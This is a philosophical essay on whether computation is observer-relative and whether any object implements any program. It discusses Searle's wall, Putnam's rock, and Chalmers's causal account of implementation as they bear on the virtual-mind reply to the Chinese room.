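A feature can be real, and fixed by physics, without being definable in physics. Physics does not define "kidney", for example, but the particles in an animal and their behavior determine whether it has a kidney, and the kidney really filters blood. Searle's official premise is that physical features do not define "symbol" or "same symbol", but his conclusion is about what is real. On Endicott's analysis, Searle has to explain how he gets from that premise to that conclusion.

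Searle's best answer is that symbols differ from kidneys because the physical facts do not fix them. A simple circuit makes his case better than his own examples do. Suppose that a gate has two inputs and puts out 7 volts only when both inputs are at 7 volts. Otherwise it puts out 4 volts. An engineer is free to let 7 volts stand for 1 or for 0:

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 7 volts is 1 | If 7 volts is 0 |
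|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

If 7 volts counts as 1, the gate computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If 7 volts counts as 0 instead, the same gate computes "or", because the output is 1 when at least one input is. Nothing inside the gate determines which label is correct, so it seems that a person has to decide which operation it performs.

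This is a good argument that labels are not part of the physics, but it is much weaker against a virtual understander, because the two labellings agree about what causes what. If an engineer relabelled every voltage in a machine that was conversing in Chinese, the machine would still give the same answers for the same electrical reasons. A defender of the reply would have no reason to think that a Chinese speaker had vanished or that a different one had appeared. The sensible position is that the understander depends on the pattern of causes that stays the same under either set of labels.

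Endicott also thought that evidence can count for or against an assignment of syntax. If an interpretation of a system's states makes sense of what the system does, and keeps doing so as the system adjusts to its surroundings, the interpretation is a well-supported hypothesis. Searle would answer that a useful description need not be true. Someone could describe a nail as computing how far to travel into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but nobody learns how hammering works by supposing that the nail follows a procedure. He is right about the nail, because calling its movement computation adds nothing to the mechanical explanation. A machine with a large program is a harder case for him, because engineers regularly explain its failures by finding a mistake in the program even though every circuit works.

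### Absent from physics, absent from nature?

Georges Rey attacked the same step more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he accepted that physics does not define syntactic properties, such as being a logical 1, but denied that they must therefore be observer-relative. Physics does not define most of the properties that other sciences study, so by the same reasoning most of the properties that biologists and geologists study would be observer-relative too.

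Searle could reply that he had a further reason in the case of symbols. He thought that a thing is a symbol only if someone uses, treats or regards it as one. This is plausible for words on a page, since the same marks could mean one thing in one language, something else in another, and be decoration to people who know neither. Rey and Searle therefore disagree about whether a machine's states are symbols in the way written words are. John Haugeland argued instead that a complex symbol requires definite processes of writing and reading, so that a system can reliably produce and retrieve it. In a computer, the circuits carry out these processes without help from an observer.

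Searle would say that circuits do not literally read or write, but cells do something similar, and nobody supposes that they need an observer. In *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, White used DNA as an example. A cell processes part of its DNA in groups of three bases, and each group stands for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein. Nothing about a group requires it to stand for a particular amino acid, so the code is arbitrary in much the way that an engineer's labels are, although no one assigned it. White argued that once such a code had arisen by accident, there were good reasons for it to persist, because a standard code makes it easier for viable variants to arise.

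Searle would naturally respond that "code" is a figure of speech here and that the cell contains only chemistry. That may be true, but a defender of virtual minds can say the same about the machine. If the word "symbol" implies a user, the defender can drop it and talk about states that other parts of the machine respond to in regular ways.

White argued more generally that a description can depend on a choice of vocabulary without the thing described depending on anyone. People chose to describe gases by their temperature and pressure instead of by the motion of each molecule, but ice would melt whatever they had chosen. Erden's *Models, maps and metaphors* describes a defence of Searle's argument that draws on Kant and assumes that applying any concept to an object requires an observer. If that made computation observer-relative, it would make gravity observer-relative too, and Searle would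 lose the contrast on which his argument depends.

### Preston's weaker thesis

John Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, rejected much of Searle's language but thought Searle had noticed something important. He saw three faults in the term "observer-relative". "Observer" wrongly suggests that watching an electronic device affects whether it computes. "Relative" suggests a choice of framework, as when a body's velocity depends on the frame in which one measures it, whereas a computer depends on something people did. The term also suggests that a device could start or stop computing because someone changed their mind about it.

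Preston argued that computation depends on an act of assignment rather than on an observer. At the lowest level of any digital computer, its designers must have assigned the binary digits to two kinds of physical state, such as a high and a low voltage, and could have assigned them the other way round. Once they have made the assignment, it is an objective fact whether the device is a computer and which functions it computes. Preston therefore held that computers literally compute, but that they do so because people made this assignment in the past. He thought that no natural science studies properties that depend on such an assignment. He argued that if scientists come to describe cells or brains as computing, they will have extended the concept of computation, perhaps for good reasons, rather than discovered that nature was already doing what our machines do.

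He compared computation to currency. Whether a piece of paper is currency depends on whether someone with the right authority, such as a central bank, gave that status to pieces of paper like it. He imagined two countries that had given different values to notes of the same size and design, so that one piece of paper was worth one dollar and five pounds at the same time.

Searle could use the comparison with money against Preston. When a central bank withdraws an old note, the note stops being money although its history is unchanged, which suggests that money depends on people's continuing attitudes and not just on a past act. But computers seem to be less like money than either philosopher supposed. A machine left on in an empty building keeps running its payroll program all night, and would do so even if everyone who knew about it had died. Preston's account fits this case better than one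 that makes computing depend on what people think now.

Preston's thesis therefore considerably weakens the objection for machines that people have built. If engineers build a computer and load it with a program that converses in Chinese, it is a plain fact that the computer runs the program, and an understander created by the program would not depend on anyone observing it. But a revised form of the objection survives, because if running a program requires someone's assignment and understanding Chinese does not, understanding still cannot consist in running a program.

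Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of the Chinese-speaking machine. Nobody designed the copy or assigned digits to its voltages, so on Preston's account it computes nothing, yet it would answer every question as the original does. If understanding consisted in computing, the original might understand Chinese while the copy could not, simply because engineers had once decided what to call the voltages in one of them. That is very hard to believe. Fred Dretske might have accepted a difference, since he thought that real beliefs need the right history, but he had in mind a history of learning or natural selection. Unlike learning, which changes how a system responds to the world, naming a voltage changes nothing in the machine.

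The defender should therefore say that if either machine understands Chinese, both do, and that what matters is the pattern of causes they share. This gives up the claim that computation as such, in Preston's sense, is enough for understanding. It keeps the rest of the virtual-mind reply, including the claims that the understander is distinct from the operator and the hardware and that other materials could support it. Searle had already granted that such patterns are there to discover. He would still deny that any of them is enough for understanding, but he could no longer give observer-relativity as his reason.

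The defender's answer depends on which patterns count as computation, because Searle believed the molecules in his wall were moving in a pattern that matched Wordstar.

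## The argument that any object runs any program

Whether Searle's wall matches Wordstar depends on what counts as a match. Searle assumed a very loose standard, which philosophers now call the simple mapping account. It holds that a system implements a computation whenever the system's successive states can be matched to the computation's. According to triviality arguments, nearly every object runs nearly every program by this standard. If these arguments succeed, a program that creates a Chinese speaker when a computer runs it should also create one when a rock does.

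### The simple mapping account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the account to papers that Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, gives a formal version. A physical system P implements a computational model M if and only if there is a way to group P's microscopic states into types, and a function f from those types to the states of M, such that:

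- whenever P is in a state of type p<sub>1</sub>, where f(p<sub>1</sub>) = m<sub>1</sub>, and the rules of M lead from m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>2</sub>, P goes into a state of type p<sub>2</sub>, where f(p<sub>2</sub>) = m<sub>2</sub>.

The grouping is necessary because physical objects usually have far more states than programs do. Even in an ordinary computer, countless slightly different arrangements of electrons all count as 7 volts.

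The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. A simple machine alternates between two states, 0 and 1. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock goes through 0101, just as the machine does. According to the simple mapping account, the rock has run the machine's program.

The account has attractions, even though this seems like a reason to give it up. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer 2019) defends it because it adds only a matching between two series of states to the mathematics of computation. It therefore applies equally to silicon, water pipes and Block's cats and mice. It also requires no observer, because a matching exists whether or not anyone has thought of it, just as a hundred chairs in an empty hall can be paired with the first hundred numbers even if nobody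 has done so.

### The pail and the wall

The earliest triviality argument came from the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss in the 1970s, and William Lycan put it into print in 1981. Hinckfuss imagined a transparent plastic pail of spring water standing in the sun. Convection currents move through the water, bacteria breed in it, and an enormous amount happens among its molecules. He asked whether all this activity might, by chance, run a human being's program for a short while. If it did, anyone who thinks running such a program is enough for a mind would have to say the pail briefly had thoughts and feelings.

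The example shows at most that a pail could run a human program by chance. It gives no reason to think that any actual pail has done so, and a believer in virtual minds might accept that a pail would have a mind in the extremely unlikely event that it did.

Searle said that his wall was running Wordstar, without mentioning that this would take luck. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. In the 1990 address, he claimed more generally that for any program there is some sufficiently complex object that runs it under some description. Taken literally, that is hardly controversial, since an office computer is such an object for Wordstar. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, which Shagrir quotes in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Searle made the stronger claim that any sufficiently complex object runs any program under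 some description. His argument about the wall needs this stronger claim, which he didn't prove.

Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996, though he meant it to discredit the notion of computing behind it. Scheutz explains the proof in *Do Walls Compute After All?*. It starts with a real computer running Wordstar and a record of what each of its registers (small stores that hold one item of data each) contains at every step. Each register is matched with a part of a wall. At each step in the record, whatever state that part of the wall is in is labelled with the register's contents. Under those labels, the wall goes through every step that the computer did.

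Copeland objected that all the computing happened outside the wall, since nobody could choose the labels without first having the record. He also objected that the labels apply only to the period the record covers. These objections show why the wall would be useless as a practical computer, but they count against the simple mapping account rather than the proof. If that account is correct, a matching only has to exist, and nobody has to be able to find it in advance or use it afterwards.

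### Putnam's rock

Putnam gave the most careful version of the argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, after turning against the view of the mind that his 1960s papers had made popular. He set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states and rules that fix which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) quotes the construction at length and uses a rock as the example.

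Putnam's automaton has two states, A and B, and no inputs or outputs. It always goes from A to B and from B back to A. Putnam sets out to show that the rock runs this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07, and so passes through the states ABABABA.

Putnam divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. At any instant the rock is in some total state, which includes every physical detail about it. He defines s<sub>1</sub> as the collection of total states that the rock is in from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. The rock is in s<sub>1</sub> whenever it is in any of them. He defines s<sub>2</sub> to s<sub>7</sub> in the same way for the later minutes. He then groups these seven states into two, A and B. The rock is in A when it is in s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>, and in B when it is in s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>.

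| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>3</sub> | s<sub>4</sub> | s<sub>5</sub> | s<sub>6</sub> | s<sub>7</sub> |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The construction works only if the rock never returns to an earlier total state. If it were in the same total state at half a minute past 12:00 and half a minute past 12:01, that state would belong to both s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, and the rock would be in A and B at once. Putnam therefore assumes the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, that an ordinary open system is in different total states at different times, because radiation and gravity reach it from natural clocks. The moon's pull on a rock, for example, changes slightly from minute to minute. Chalmers points out that signals from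 several sources might cancel out and leave a system free to repeat itself, but he accepts the principle for the sake of argument, since a result about every system that does not repeat itself would be striking enough.

The argument works for any automaton. For one that cycles through three states, A could be s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>, B could be s<sub>2</sub> or s<sub>5</sub>, and C could be s<sub>3</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>. The same rock would then pass through ABCABCA in the same seven minutes. A longer program only requires shorter slices of time. For a run of a million steps, each slice would last a little under half a millisecond.

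One objection is that A is not a real state of the rock but a list of unrelated conditions under one name. In a computer, all the arrangements of electrons that count as 7 volts affect the next gate in the same way. The conditions in s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>3</sub> seem to have nothing in common except the label Putnam gave them. Chalmers doubts that this objection can succeed by itself. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states has to be objective too, and nobody has found an objective line that would exclude states like A. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time. Putnam uses the clock only to pick them out, as someone might pick out a colour by calling it the colour of the sky at noon. If the rock had been in one of those total states at midnight, it would have been in A at midnight.

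Putnam argued that being in state A causes the rock to go into state B, because the rock's total state, together with everything that reaches it from outside, determines what it does next. Chalmers rejects this step, and his own account of implementation begins from his objection to it.

Curtis-Trudel sketches a more general argument for the same conclusion that relies on little more than counting. If a rock has at least as many states as a program, we can group the rock's states into exactly as many types as the program has states. We can then pair each type with a different program state and define a relation among the types that copies the program's transitions. The mathematics is sound, but the relation we define need not match the order in which the rock actually changes. Putnam's construction avoids this problem by starting with the order in which the rock goes through its states and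 labeling them afterwards.

### Questions and answers

Putnam's result concerns automata without inputs or outputs, and he recognised that he could not simply extend it to automata that have them. A conversation program has both, because it takes in questions and gives out answers. Although we can group a rock's inner states however we like, we can't count just any event as receiving a Chinese question on a slip of paper.

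For these automata, he claimed only that a system implements any automaton that would give the same outputs in response to the same inputs. The method is the same as before. The system goes through a series of inner states as it takes in questions and gives answers, and we label each one with the state the automaton would be in at that point.

Chalmers shows how odd the result is by comparing two machines that print 0 whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else. The second carries out a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. If Putnam's claim is right, the first machine also runs the second one's program.

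Putnam aimed this argument at functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functionalists had always distinguished their view from behaviourism, which explains mental states in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. If any system with the right behaviour also has the right inner organisation, then, as Putnam put it, functionalism "would imply behaviorism".

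The same problem arises for anyone who thinks a virtual understander needs more than good answers. Theories that base meaning on connections among states require a rich network of states rather than a list of ready-made answers. But if a machine used such a list to give the same answers to the same questions, Putnam's claim implies that it would also be running the network program. Defenders could then no longer say that the list lacks the organisation that understanding requires.

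Shagrir notes that the argument depends on what makes something an input. If an input is whatever plays a certain role in the program, we can assign inputs as freely as inner states. A change in the sunlight could then count as a question about breakfast, and rocks would run every conversational program. If inputs and outputs have to be of particular physical kinds, rocks don't run these programs, but then only those inputs and outputs distinguish a rock from a brain.

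The three arguments therefore differ a good deal in scope:

| Example | Which objects? | Which programs? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinckfuss's pail | A pail of water in the sun, perhaps by chance | A human being's program, for a short time | None |
| Searle's wall | Any sufficiently complex object | Any program, if the object is big enough | None from Searle; Copeland proved a version later |
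| Putnam's rock | Every open system that never repeats a total state | Every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs, over any chosen period | Yes |

Putnam's theorem does not establish Searle's claim that a wall runs Wordstar, because the theorem covers only automata without inputs, and Wordstar responds to a keyboard. Copeland's proof comes closer, but it matches the wall only to one recorded session of the program. Shagrir observes that Putnam labels the state of the rock as a whole, whereas Copeland labels separate parts of the wall.

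### A dilemma for virtual minds

Schweizer sets out the argument from triviality to minds step by step, using Hinckfuss's pail. Applied to the rock and the virtual-mind reply, it runs as follows:

1. Running the right program is enough to create someone who understands Chinese.
2. An object runs a program whenever there is a way to match its successive states to the program's.
3. There is a way to match the rock's states to the right program.
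4. So the rock contains someone who understands Chinese.

If the argument works for one program, it works for countless others. In the same seven minutes, the rock would match the programs of a Chinese speaker who loves hamburgers, another who hates them, and Cole's Korean speaker. The positive version of the virtual-mind reply, with the understander as Cole described it, would then imply that the rock hosts complete people with memories and opinions. This goes further than the panpsychists' belief that rocks or their smallest parts have mental properties of some kind.

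A defender might say that the rock can't run the right program because nobody can talk to it. This is a reasonable answer to Putnam's theorem as it stands. But suppose we write into the program all the questions that the people outside Searle's room ask in one afternoon. The new program needs no input, so the theorem applies to it. A Chinese speaker who is blind, deaf and paralysed can still understand Chinese, so it is hard to insist that understanding would disappear just because the questions came from inside the machine.

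Another reply is that a matching counts only if somebody chooses it. Curtis-Trudel argues for something like this as an account of how computer scientists use programs in explanations. A laptop that sorts a list by one method takes time proportional to the square of the list's length, while one that uses a better method takes far less time on a long list. If every laptop used every method, the method could not explain how long the sorting took. Nor could engineers explain a machine's failures by finding a mistake in its program, since the machine would also be running the corrected version.

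Curtis-Trudel's solution is that a system implements a program only relative to a way of labelling its states, and that the context usually settles which labelling is relevant. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who hands over a pile of playing cards and asks "how many?" has not asked a complete question, because there are fifty-two cards but only one pack. Once the person says what to count, the answer is a plain fact. Similarly, once engineers have settled how to label a laptop's voltages, which sorting method the laptop uses is a plain fact.

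Treating computation as relative to a labelling works well for explaining laptops but badly for explaining how a program could create a person. The rock contains a Chinese speaker under one labelling and not under another. If all labellings are equally good, all the speakers exist, and the rock again contains many of them. If a speaker exists only when somebody has chosen a labelling that fits, it starts to exist when that person makes the choice and stops when they choose differently. The existence of someone who really understands Chinese does not depend on other people's choices in that way.

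If the simple mapping account is correct, defenders of the positive claim must accept either that rocks contain countless understanders or that whether there is an understander depends on which mapping somebody has picked.

Schweizer avoids both outcomes by giving up premise 1. He keeps the simple mapping account and agrees that the pail runs whatever program the brain does, but he argues that a mind must also interact with the world in many complex ways, which the pail doesn't. This position is reasonable, and it resembles the concession some defenders make when they put the computer in a robot. But it weakens the virtual-mind reply. If the pail runs the same program as the robot, the program can't explain why only the robot understands, so the explanation must include something else the robot has.

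Most critics have attacked premise 2 instead. They want an account of implementation that excludes the rock because of its own properties, not because nobody has labeled it.

### Why this is not the argument from observer-relativity

Searle thought that syntax is observer-relative, and he treated the wall as a consequence of that deeper point. Shagrir reads him as using the wall as evidence for it, but Searle was willing to give up the claim about the wall without giup the point about syntax. He thought programmers were right to regard universal realisation as a quirk of Turing's original definitions, and the computer scientist Brian Smith and others were already working on stricter definitions that required a mechanism to be programmable and controllable.

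The argument that any object runs any program is independent of the argument that computation is observer-relative, because how many objects have a feature doesn't settle whether the feature depends on an observer. Everything has mass, which is observer-independent, while the few things that are five-dollar bills are so only relative to observers. The two conclusions are also in some tension. If the simple mapping account is true, the wall runs Wordstar whether or not anyone ever thinks about it, but Searle held that no program runs on a machine without an observer.

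A defender of virtual minds therefore has to answer both the argument that any object runs any program and the objection that computation is observer-relative. A stricter account of implementation might imply that the rock contains no understanders without showing that computers run programs independently of us. The earlier answer to observer-relativity, that the understander depends on a pattern that stays the same under any labels, also needs a stricter account. If a pattern requires only a matching between an object's states and a program's states, the rock has the pattern too.

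## Causal conditions for running a program

Under Putnam's labels, the rock goes through the right states in the right order. Chalmers grants this but denies that the rock is running the program, because a program also specifies what would happen in situations that never come up. In his 1996 paper, he tries out a series of conditions for running a program, adding another whenever he finds a simple object that could still meet the current one.

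### What the rock would have done

If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been slightly cooler from then on, and would have passed through total states that it never actually entered and that Putnam never labelled. So A led to B only because the surroundings happened to be as they were. Putnam's argument that A causes B took as given everything that would reach the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers replies that this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state will be fixed.

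Putnam's labels also leave out any state the automaton has but doesn't enter on this run. An automaton might have the rules that A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to D. The rock spends its seven minutes in A and B, and nothing about it corresponds to the rule for C. Chalmers says Putnam matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run. Similarly, a recording of one side of a telephone call matches one run of a conversation, but it would give the same answers if the caller asked something else.

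For an automaton without inputs, Chalmers therefore requires a mapping f from physical states to formal states that covers every formal state and meets this condition:

- for every rule that leads from a formal state P to a formal state Q, if the system is in a physical state p, where f(p) = P, this causes it to go into a physical state q, where f(q) = Q.

The counterfactual condition is that the "if" covers all, or nearly all, of the situations in which the system might be in p, including those that never arise.

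Putnam had considered an objection like this and dismissed it, arguing that counterfactuals depend on vague judgements about which possible worlds are most like ours. This vagueness may be a problem for the claim that the rock would not have gone into B if it had not been in A, but Chalmers needs only the simpler claim that A leads to B however the rock came to be in A. He compares this requirement to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only from 12:00 to 12:07 today.

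Many philosophers thought that the counterfactual condition was enough to defeat triviality arguments. Mark Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, names Ned Block as one of them and says that Chalmers at first thought so too. The condition fits how we talk about machines, since we call something an adding machine only if it would have given the right answer to a different sum.

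### A clock and a dial

In the 1996 paper, however, Chalmers shows that the condition is easy to meet. He calls part of a system a clock if it reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can be in any of many states and stays in the one it starts in. Radioactive decay might provide a clock, and marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Chalmers proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

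Take an automaton with four states, in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. Write [i, j] for the state of a system whose clock is in its i-th state and whose dial is in its j-th. Suppose that the dial in fact stands at 1. We label [1, 1] as A and label the states that come after it with the states that follow A. C and D have not come up, so we pick C and assign it to [1, 2], the state in which the system would have started if the dial had stood at 2. We then label the states after [1, 2] with the states that follow C:

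| Clock state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

Every state of the automaton now appears somewhere in the table, though a larger automaton might need more dial settings. A is always followed by B, and C would be followed by D if the dial were set to 2, although it never is. These transitions are reliable because the clock would keep running regardless of outside conditions. The states in the last column also need successors, so Chalmers supposes that the clock never runs out of new states.

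Requiring a clock and a dial does little to rule out a Chinese-speaking rock because, as Sprevak notes, anyone can add both to an object by putting a wristwatch inside it.

Chalmers thinks the problem is with the automata rather than the condition. An automaton without inputs has only one possible next state from each state, so its possible histories are a few sequences of states that may merge or loop. A videotape of someone's life could go through a matching series of states, but in his view it would not think, because it could not have gone differently if events around it had been different.

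This also gives Chalmers an answer to the trick of writing an afternoon's questions into the program so that it needs no input. The difficulty was that a Chinese speaker who is blind, deaf and paralysed still understands Chinese. Chalmers says that this person's brain does have inputs, because stimulating the visual cortex would change the brain's state in interesting ways, although nothing is stimulating it. A program that only goes through a fixed list of states has no such unused possibilities.

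### The machine that tests for primes by printing 0

In an automaton with inputs and outputs, each rule specifies the next state and the output for a given current state and input. A clock and a dial cannot follow such rules on their own, because the clock moves to the same next state whatever question it receives, and a conversation program has to go into different states after different questions.

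A system can get around this by keeping a record of its inputs. Chalmers says that a system has an input memory if part of it enters a different state for each possible series of inputs, as a tape would if every input left a separate mark on it. He proves that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system. We label the blank tape with the automaton's starting state, and each possible record with the state the automaton would be in after receiving those inputs. We use other settings of the dial for any states this leaves out.

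Chalmers's two machines both print 0 whatever number they receive, but one first works out whether the number is prime. The other can be given a tape and a dial. If it then receives 7, followed by a blank input at every later step, we can label the record "7" as "about to divide 7 by 2", the record "7, blank" as "about to divide 7 by 3", and so on until the calculation would be over. If it had received 8, it would have had a different record, with a label appropriate to 8. Every transition is therefore correct, including the ones that never happen, so the machine counts as testing for primes although it only writes down its inputs and prints 0. Chalmers finds this quite counterintuitive, but he thinks we must accept it as long as we describe machines in this way.

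This brings back the problem of the list of ready-made answers. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes a machine that passes an hour-long typed conversation test with almost no organisation. Its programmers list everything a judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each, in the character of Block's Aunt Bubbles. Below each reply they list everything the judge could type next, again with one reply to each, until the replies cover the whole hour. Asked to explain general relativity, the machine answers, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a jukebox". The list would be too large to exist in a universe like ours, but the description is coherent.

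The jukebox's place in its branching list depends on everything the judge has typed, so it already has an input memory. If it also had a dial, then for the hour its list covers it would implement every automaton that would have given the same replies, however complex the automaton's network of states. Chalmers thinks the case is not entirely clear, because the list ends after an hour and the automaton may run longer. But human lives are also finite, so this is a weak reason to say that the jukebox lacks the program.

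### Separate parts for separate parts of the state

Chalmers concluded that the trouble comes from treating each state of a program as a single item with no parts. The state of a real computer consists of the contents of a great many memory cells, and the state of a brain consists of the states of billions of neurons. He therefore introduced combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of substates, [S<sup>1</sup>, S<sup>2</sup>, ..., S<sup>n</sup>]. Each can take a limited number of values, and a separate rule for each gives its next value on the basis of the whole current list and any inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if:

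1. each substate corresponds to a distinct physical region of the system, and
2. there is a mapping from the states of each region to the values of its substate such that, for every combination of values and inputs, being in a matching physical state causes the system to go into a physical state that matches the next list and to give the right output.

A small example has no inputs and two substates, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, X takes Y's previous value, and Y takes the opposite of X's previous value.

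| Now | Next |
|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 0 |

If we treat each line as one state without parts, the automaton cycles through four states, and a single clock implements it. Two clocks side by side, one for X and one for Y, fail the test for implementing it with separate parts. If we label the first four ticks of X's clock 0, 0, 1, 1 and those of Y's clock 0, 1, 1, 0, and start the clocks together, they go through the right combinations in the right order. But if Y's clock had started one tick ahead, X would have been 0 and Y would have been 1, so X should have become 1 next. Instead, X's clock would have moved to its second tick, which is labelled 0, because Y's clock does not affect it. Two switches would pass the test if they were wired so that each responded to the other in the right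 way.

The test gets harder quickly as the number of parts grows. A hundred parts with two values each have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and the system would have to respond correctly to any of them. Putnam's rock could not pass this test for a program that converses in Chinese.

Chalmers found two faults in his own account. One is that a system could in principle meet his definition without, he thinks, really running the program. Imagine a system with three parts, each of which records the complete contents of all three at every step. Each part then holds so much information about the past that we can always label its states to fit the program, even for combinations that never occur. But the records triple in length at every step. After a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as long as at the start, and the system soon outgrows the known universe. Chalmers suggests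 requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but leaves the details to others. The fault is a minor problem for a defender of virtual minds, since no wall or rock could work like that.

The other fault is more relevant to virtual machines. Many ordinary computers break the rule that each substate needs its own region, because they move data around while a program is running, so one item in the program may be in different places at different times. But without some such rule, the parts would no longer have to be real, and we could label a single clock "X = 0" at some ticks and "Y = 0" at others. Chalmers suggests that the computer implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers to each item's location, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this automaton with the program. This two-stage account resembles the layers beneath a chess program, so defenders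 of a virtual understander should be happy to accept it.

### Chalmers's answer to Searle

Near the end of the paper, Chalmers says that even if the states of Searle's wall correspond to Wordstar's, they almost certainly don't cause one another in the way that the program requires. Whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter, even if computation is not "intrinsic to physics". Nearly every system implements several automata, some of them extremely simple. Chalmers allows that computational descriptions are observer-relative in the weak sense that we choose which of these automata to talk about, but our choice does not make a description true.

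This rules out the wall example, which Searle was willing to give up anyway. It also avoids his main argument, because Chalmers's definition doesn't mention symbols. Searle said that someone has to treat a voltage as a 1, but on Chalmers's account the voltage only has to affect the rest of the machine as the program's rules require. Chalmers calls implementation the easy half of the story and admits that his paper doesn't settle whether any such causal pattern could be enough for understanding.

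Chalmers also applies his account to the Chinese room, which he says contains two combinatorial-state automata. The causal organisation of the man's brain implements one, and the causal organisation among the marks on the paper implements the other. If the marks had been different, other marks would have followed, just as in a computer or a brain. The man helps to bring about these changes, but that doesn't make the second organisation part of the first. Chalmers therefore expects two minds, and he suggests attributing a mind to a physical system together with an automaton it implements, rather than to the system alone. This gives the virtual-mind reply a definition of implementation and explains how one physical system could support two subjects, as Cole had supposed, provided that implementing the right automaton is enough for a subject.

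### Reading, functions and the work of translation

Another candidate for the missing condition comes from John Haugeland's definition of a digital system, published in the 1980s. It requires that the system can reliably write and read its symbols, and that the writing and reading can succeed completely. For example, a chess player can put a bishop on a particular square, and anyone who looks later can tell exactly which square it is on.

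Putnam's state A fails this test, because nothing in the rock responds in the same way to the different conditions he grouped under that label. Haugeland's condition comes close to providing the objective line between natural and artificial states that Chalmers could not find, because under it the system's own workings determine which of its states count as alike.

It also handles the machine that prints 0. Chalmers noticed that the machine's tape makes no difference to what it prints, and he considered requiring every state to be causally relevant. He was unsure this would work, since a real prime tester that always prints 0 also does a long calculation that makes no difference to the output. But the two machines differ internally, because the later steps of a real prime tester read the results of the earlier ones, while nothing reads the other machine's tape.

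The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain items according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences among the items, not on what they are made of. In a digital computer, the items are strings of digits, and processors act on them. On this account, Searle's stomach doesn't compute because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food and could not be carried out on pebbles or voltages.

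The difficulty is the word "function". Piccinini holds that a thing's function is its regular contribution to the goals of organisms. A brain could have the function of computing because computing helps an animal to survive. A laptop has it because computing serves the laptop's users. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, also prefers a mechanistic account based on functions and argues that it makes computation independent of anyone's perspective. That may well be right about brains, but the account has an unwelcome consequence for machines. As on Preston's account, the copy that lightning made in the swamp would compute nothing, in this case because it would have no function unless some organism benefited from it. A defender of virtual minds can use Piccinini's description of the mechanism without requiring that the mechanism benefit any organism.

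A different argument is that the mapping does all the computing in the wall and the rock. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, an online essay, rejects the three examples in its title on grounds of computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier made an argument of this kind about a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. To get a move out of the waterfall, we would need one procedure that turns a position on the board into a state of the water and another that turns a later state of the water into a move. If those procedures could find the move just as quickly without the water, the waterfall contributes nothing. Copeland had made much the same argument about his wall.

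On the simple mapping account, nobody has to carry out the translation, but we can restate the argument as a condition on the mapping. A system runs a program only if there is a mapping that would take much less work to apply than running the program would. How much work a mapping takes is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone applies the mapping. The weak point of this condition is that "much less" has no obvious cutoff, and it would be strange if a person's existence depended on which side of a cutoff the mapping fell.

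### Doubts about Chalmers's account

Sprevak admires Chalmers's account but makes three objections to it. The first is that it doesn't cover every kind of computer. A Turing machine keeps the data on its tape separate from the control states of its head. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass over every square in between. Chalmers translates the head and the tape into one long list of substates, and the list doesn't show which substates were data or which ones the machine could reach immediately. Sprevak grants that one could add these distinctions. But different types of computer need incompatible additions, so he doubts that a single formalism could describe them all without distortion.

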